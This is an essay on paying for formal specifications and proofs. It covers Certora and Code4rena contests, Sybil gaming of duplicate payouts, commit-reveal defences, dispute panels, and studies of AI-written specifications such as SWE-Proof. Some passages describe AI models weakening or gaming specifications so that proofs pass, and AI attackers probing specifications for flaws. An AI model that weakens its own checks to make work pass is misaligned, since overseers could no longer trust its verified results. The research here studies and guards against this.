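| Contest | Entrants | Rules written | Rules that caught a planted bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blend | 21 | 996 | 229 (23%) |
| Aquarius | 26 | 1,627 | 456 (28%) |

One rule for Blend requires that depositing an amount and then withdrawing it leaves the pool unchanged. It caught three planted bugs. The rules that caught none may still be useful, since a rule can describe an important property that no planted bug broke.

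In an earlier scheme, Certora's *Continuous Formal Verification* offered $2,000 for three good rules and $500 for each further one, up to $10,000 per project. Paying per rule gives entrants a reason to split one broad rule into several narrow ones. Scoring rules by the planted bugs they catch avoids this incentive, but entrants can raise that score with rules that merely copy the program's code. Certora therefore reserves the right to remove planted bugs that only low-quality rules caught, so a person still has to judge quality.

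If n entrants catch a planted bug, they share 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ points equally. A sole finder gets 1 point, two finders get 0.45 each, and three get 0.27 each. Code4rena, which runs security contests, introduced this formula to discourage people from entering the same work under several names.

*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, by the pseudonymous security researcher Drastic Watermelon (2025), shows that reducing the payout for duplicate reports doesn't always deter entrants from submitting the same bug from a second account. If one rival has found the bug, an entrant with two accounts gets 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 points instead of 0.45, and the rival's share falls from 0.45 to 0.27. The trick loses money only when nobody else has found the bug. Code4rena now multiplies the payout by 0.85 instead of 0.9 for each duplicate, which reduces the profit but doesn't remove it. The attacker has to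 guess what rivals have found, but some contests make this easier by announcing duplicates before the deadline. Certora's rules avoid this by keeping entries private and revealing the scored bugs at the end.

A challenge platform could run contests by planting bugs in an author's reference solution and paying outsiders to add postconditions that catch them. This would help strengthen weak specifications, but it wouldn't reveal errors in the reference solution itself, because every new postcondition has to accept the original program.

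### When and how to pay

A platform that pays for proofs also has to prevent theft. In the discussion that Fomin started about TheoremMarketplace, Bolton Bailey asked whether someone who handles blockchain transactions could replace his account with their own and collect his bounty. Fomin thought a thief could copy a submission and pay a higher fee to have it processed first. Adam Kurkiewicz suggested a remedy that Proofgold already used in a similar form:

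1. The solver calculates a cryptographic hash of the proof and posts only the hash. Including the solver's account name and a random number in the hashed text makes a copied hash useless to anyone else.
2. Once the system has recorded the hash and its time, the solver publishes the proof.
3. The system checks the proof against the hash and pays the solver with the earliest valid hash.

This also works for reports of faulty specifications. On an ordinary website, it lets solvers prove that they were first even if the operator is dishonest.

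Bailey also proposed delaying every payout by about a week. If someone discovered a proof of `False` in that time, control of the money would pass to an account whose payments several people must approve. A delay is at least as useful against bad specifications, provided the platform publishes the winning program immediately. Anyone who sees a one-line program about to earn $500 in the fraudulent route challenge will suspect the specification.

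The delay should lead to a correction without punishing honest solvers. If a solver's program does everything the description asks, the platform can still pay for it and then fix the specification that would have accepted less. Certora also allows for errors by the judges. It publishes preliminary results and gives entrants 72 hours to show that they caught a bug the judges had marked as missed.

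### The objection that money attracts cheating

Besides raising concerns about Lean's security, Mario Carneiro objected to Fomin's bounties because people look first for ways to cheat, so "money can actually hurt your chances of getting a satisfactory answer". He pointed out that volunteers answer most questions on the Lean forum. They benefit in other ways, such as in their careers, but have no reason to pass off a trick as an answer.

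Fomin hoped to get the incentives right. He was starting with play money and planned to use tiny sums later. Niels Voss thought occasionally losing a small amount to a trick might be acceptable, since each loss would reveal a weakness.

The contests partly support Carneiro. Spec Hunt's entrants found hundreds of errors for points alone, while Certora has to guard its prize money against rules that copy code and entries under several names. But points also attract some cheating, since Spec Hunt needs defences against it too. Volunteers also leave gaps because they choose what interests them, and an obscure challenge about tax rules may interest nobody.

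Paying contributors seems safest when a computer can confirm exactly what the platform wants to buy, such as a proof that a specification is unsatisfiable or a second accepted output for a challenge that should have only one. Paying authors for each challenge they publish is much riskier, because it rewards quantity while quality remains hard to measure.

### Who rules on a dispute about intent

Suppose someone reports that the upload specification accepts `uploads/../settings`. Lean can confirm this, but the author may reply that the description never said files had to stay inside the folder. If a $900 deposit depends on the answer, neither of them can judge the dispute.

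Existing schemes appoint judges. Certora decided how serious each bug was in the 2023 contest, and Spec Hunt relies on its AI agent and human reviewers. A challenge platform could use its own staff, but they shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because they would then earn money by ruling against authors.

An open vote would again let an attacker gain influence by creating many accounts. A small panel, drawn at random from users with a good record, is harder to control. If an attacker controls a fifth of the eligible accounts, the chance of getting a majority is about 10 percent on a panel of three and 6 percent on a panel of five.

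The platform can reduce the number of cases the panel hears by borrowing SPRIG's order of events. The person reporting the fault puts down a small fee and submits a specific input and output. The author can admit the fault and lose only part of the deposit, or contest it and risk the whole amount. Only contested cases go to the panel. Examples in the description can settle some of these cases if the platform makes the examples binding when the author posts the challenge.

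The panel also needs a third verdict besides "faulty" and "correct", because the description may support both readings, as some descriptions in CLEVER did. When it does, the platform should return the deposit and the fee, ask the author to clarify the description, and publish the result as a new version.

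## Who should write the specification

A panel can rule on a dispute about intent only after somebody has noticed a fault, so it also matters who writes the specification. Normally the contributor who posts the challenge writes it. A platform could instead give the job to its staff, the solver, an AI system, several independent writers, or the people who will use the code.

### Contributors and platform staff

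The best contributor is someone who needs the program. A company that wants a verified file parser knows which files it has to read, and it suffers if the specification is wrong. Someone who posts puzzles for points has less reason to care. Even careful specialists get about one specification in ten wrong, and a contributor who misunderstands the task will usually make the same mistake in both the specification and the description.

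Lean Eval lets strangers propose problems, but its maintainers decide which statements to trust. According to Reservoir, each problem has a `Challenge.lean` file that solvers may not edit, and solvers put their proofs in separate files. Every statement has a named submitter and a revision number. Statements may not use three large outside libraries that solutions may use, which limits the definitions a reader has to trust. Some statements do import Tau Ceti, whose code is written by AI systems.

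This works partly because of the kind of problems Lean Eval includes. According to the Lean website, problems should mostly use existing Mathlib definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup", and preferably have a published solution. Reviewers therefore have something to compare the statement with. The organiser used three AI systems to prepare many of the problems, so a trusted statement is one that a person vouches for, even if an AI system drafted it.

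The strongest objection to having staff write specifications is that it doesn't scale. The collection behind the Lean leaderboard has at least 264 problems, the number its top entrant had solved, but a platform that produces training data may need tens of thousands. Its staff would also have to know the subject of every challenge. Trusted authors make mistakes too, as researchers did when they wrote CLEVER's references.

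### The solver

By the time solvers finish a program, they may understand the task better than the person who described it, and may know of unusual cases that the description omits. But a solver who also writes the specification can make it easy to satisfy, or describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

The best evidence on solver-written specifications comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which uses the 500 bug reports and feature requests in SWE-bench Verified, each with an official fix. For each one, AI agents wrote a specification of the corrected behaviour and a reference program with a proof. The agents did this separately in Nagini, Lean, and Velvet, a Lean-based language for imperative programs.

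In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the program to return a box that contains every original point and has a point touching each side. Without the second requirement, a program could return an enormous box and still meet the specification.

The agents that wrote these specifications could see the official fix, the faulty code and the tests. The reference program had to verify against the specification, and the original faulty program had to fail. AI attackers then looked for faults in each specification. One had to write a program that verified but that a reader of the bug report would call wrong. The verifier checked each program, so the result did not depend on the attacker's opinion. Another looked for situations in which the specification and the bug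 report disagreed. When an attack succeeded, the specification went back for revision, and the attack became a permanent test.

In the final audit of about 3,000 specifications, which included a second set of tasks and versions in structured English, the attacker that wrote wrong programs broke two and got no clear result on two more. The team left all four out of the release. The rate is low mostly because earlier attacks had already led to revisions. AI attackers may also miss the same flaws as the AI agents that wrote the specifications. The researchers checked some of the tasks by hand and found no errors.

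The team then had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications as a solver, with only the bug report and the project's code. In one experiment, Claude wrote a specification and a sample program that satisfied the specification. A panel of three AI auditors rejected 39 percent of the specifications in Lean, 40 percent in Velvet and 54 percent in Nagini. In another experiment, Claude also had to repair the real code, and the rejection rates were 64 percent for Nagini and a little over half for each of the other two languages. A stronger AI judge in the second audit may partly explain the increase for Nagini.

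Most of the rejected specifications left something out. On average, 42.5 percent covered only part of the behaviour that the report asked for, while only 3.9 percent accepted a faulty version of a function they did cover. These faults also made the specifications less useful to Claude, as its success rates show:

| What Claude had to work with | Tasks resolved, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks resolved, SWE-bench Pro |
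| --- | --- | --- |
| The report and the code | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| The same, plus a verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 49.2–50.8% |
| A specification from SWE-Proof, plus a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 55.8–59.9% |

The ranges cover the three formal languages. Some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came about because the supplied specification showed which functions to change. On SWE-bench Pro, where the official fixes are about ten times as large, even a supplied specification did not help. The team suggests that the specification drew Claude's attention to the part of the task it described and away from the rest.

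SWE-Proof does not show that solvers write bad specifications because they are solvers. The other specifications also came from AI agents, but those agents could see the official fix and had their work attacked and revised many times. In one task about the library scikit-learn, the bug report suggested capping a threshold at 1, while the official fix set it to infinity. A specification based on the report alone would probably have rejected the official fix. A contributor with a trusted reference solution can get both advantages on an ordinary platform.

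Still, a correct program is poor evidence that its solver wrote a good specification. About half of the specifications failed the audit even when Claude's repair passed the project's tests. But when Claude received a finished specification and had to prove a program against it, it kept at least 99.9 percent of the clauses. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model writes a specification from the requirement, checks and refines it, and may not change it once coding starts. This rule prevents the model from weakening the specification to finish a proof, but the original specification may still be weak.

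### An AI system working from the description

An AI system that never submits a solution has no bounty to gain, costs little and can write in any formal language. It does best when the description is already precise. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, which turned the public standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions and generated verified parsers from them.

Short descriptions written by strangers are harder to turn into specifications. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on writing preconditions and postconditions as Python functions for 2,347 LeetCode problems. The best model got every check right for 48.6 percent of the problems. On 500 tasks from real software projects, the best result was 20.2 percent, although many of the failures on these tasks came from connecting the checks to the project's code.

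In one LeetCode problem, a program must replace every period in an internet address with `[.]`. A model wrote a correct program, but its postcondition also required the result to contain no periods. Since `[.]` contains a period, the postcondition rejected the right answer. More often, the specifications for LeetCode problems were too loose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted every valid example for 88 percent of the problems but rejected every invalid example for only 55 percent.

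Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote passing programs for 91 percent of the LeetCode problems and passing specifications for 42 percent. The difference is partly due to a strict test, with more than 200 checks per problem. On average, the model's specifications handled over 90 percent of the checks correctly. But a solver can exploit a single flaw in a specification, so the 42 percent figure is more relevant for a platform.

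These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better on small problems, as their results on *Verus-SpecGym* show. In the audit of CLEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 also made far fewer errors than the people who wrote the references. For a challenge like sorting, a current AI model may therefore write a better specification than a typical contributor. But for changes to real software, SWE-Proof suggests that about half of a strong model's first drafts still have a serious fault.

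An AI model also needs better feedback than a verifier's approval. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), apparently a later version of *VeriAct*, examined 14,936 specifications that a Java verifier had accepted. AI models had written nearly all of them from existing code. Almost 23 percent had no postcondition, and only 36 percent both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

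One example from Misu and colleagues is a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The AI-written postcondition was too weak. It required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so `a` could become `Q`. The precondition was too strict, because it excluded characters such as `+`. Misu and colleagues therefore scored preconditions and postconditions separately, checking each for being too weak and too strict. With these scores as feedback, Codex and Claude Code wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, including when judged on tests they had not seen.

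### Several independent authors

A platform can commission several specifications of the same task and publish one only if they agree. This protects against one author's mistake and against a dishonest author who cannot influence the others.

SWE-Proof gives a rough idea of how much protection repeated attempts provide. Claude wrote a Nagini specification for each of the 500 tasks four times. All four passed the audit for 118 tasks, and all four failed for 139. The other 243 tasks had both passes and failures, so comparing the attempts might have exposed a fault. If failures had been independent, all four attempts would have failed on only about 32 tasks. The actual number was more than four times as high because some tasks are harder than others and one model repeats its own mistakes.

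Requiring every version to agree would also block some tasks that have a passing specification. For Claude's four attempts, these would have included at least the 243 tasks with mixed results. When versions disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and a majority vote is unsafe if most writers have overlooked the same requirement. On a large task, the versions may not describe the same functions, which makes them hard to compare by proof.

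### The people who will use the code

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because it is correct only if it matches what the user wants. For example, "remove duplicates" from `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` could mean keeping one 2, which gives `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, or removing both, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`. An expert in Lean can formalize either reading but can't tell which one the user meant.

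Most users can't write a formal specification, but they can answer questions about examples. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does this in four steps:

1. An AI model writes several programs from the description.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the programs give different outputs.
3. It shows the user an input with a possible output, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
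4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and asks again if necessary.

Suppose the description asks for the elements that two lists share. For `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]`, TiCoder might ask the user whether `[2, 2]` is right. A "no" means that each shared element should appear only once. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40 percent without it. The study was small, used benchmark problems and measured how well people judged programs, so it is only indirect evidence about specifications.

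The same questions could expose the fault in the upload challenge. If one AI-written program rejects the file name `../settings` and another accepts it, the platform can ask the user whether a visitor should be able to overwrite the site's settings. The user can answer without knowing Lean or what `..` means. But if every program accepts the name, the platform has no disagreement to ask about. Lahiri notes that searching for disagreements also takes a lot of computation when programs are large.

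The main objection to having the user write the specification is that an open platform often has no particular user when somebody posts a challenge. Later users may also want different things, such as whether a sort must be stable. The contributor can answer the questions in their place, and the platform can publish the answers beside the specification. A later user can then check a few examples against their own needs before relying on the code.

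### Specifications too long to read

In July 2025, a Lean user pointed GasStationManager to research in which an AI model generates code, specification and documentation together. GasStationManager broadly agreed with the research's goals but answered that humans should "own" the specification for reasons of AI safety. They should at least be closely involved in creating it and ultimately take responsibility for it. They could still have help writing it, as the app that GasStationManager had just announced was due to get a feature that translates descriptions into formal specifications.

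Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, divides the work similarly: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Like Pollack, he would have people skip the proof and read the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda concedes that translating a theorem into Lean is hard and that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. But he argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof.

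Both views suit short specifications. For the sorting challenge, an AI system can write the draft, and the contributor can read its two theorems, answer questions about examples and take responsibility under their own name. Miranda's argument is even stronger for hard mathematics. According to Lean's news page, someone submitted a 1.2-million-line proof to Lean Eval in July 2026. But Lean Eval's statements should need only about a page of new definitions.

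The saving largely disappears for small changes to ordinary software. In SWE-Proof, the median official fix adds four lines and removes two, while the median specification file has between 100 and 151 lines, depending on the language. These files include a reference program, but even without it, the Nagini files contain more lines of specification than of code. A user can still read one such file, but reading all 1,500 in the three formal languages, at an hour each, would take a person most of a working year. SWE-Proof describes re-deriving everything by hand as "not tractable at this scale" and relies on automatic checks and AI attackers instead.

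A large program's specification may be shorter than its code and still too long for anyone to read closely. In one example from Paltenghi and Chandra, a code change has more than 100,000 characters. Its AI-written description, in ordinary English, has just under 10,000 and lists 34 requirements. Across their 72 projects, the code was on average 5.6 times as long as such a description. At that ratio, ten million characters of code would need a description of about 1.8 million characters, the length of several novels.

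Shortening the text can remove requirements that matter. In the same example, an AI agent's rebuild of the program from the full description met all 12 conditions the researchers checked, while another rebuild from the developer's much shorter summary met three.

Another weakness in Miranda's argument is that a careful reader can fail to notice a missing requirement. Omission was the most common fault in Claude's specifications for SWE-Proof, and each omission made the text shorter and easier to read. Lahiri gives an example in which expert reviewers labelled a specification "strong" even though it had the same gap as the one in the MutDafny study.

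Only a weaker form of GasStationManager's view holds up better for long specifications. A named owner can settle disputed cases and correct faults without having read every line. Users can turn to the owner when the code fails, but the owner's signature is little evidence that the specification is right.

People would have less to review if they stated only the consequences they care about most. The owner of a file-storage system might write that no visitor can change a file outside `uploads`. An AI system could then write the hundreds of lines that specify the rest of the system, and prove that every program meeting them also has this property. The owner would need to read only that one statement and its definitions. The proof would not cover a property the owner forgot to state, so the rest of the specification would still need tests and attackers.
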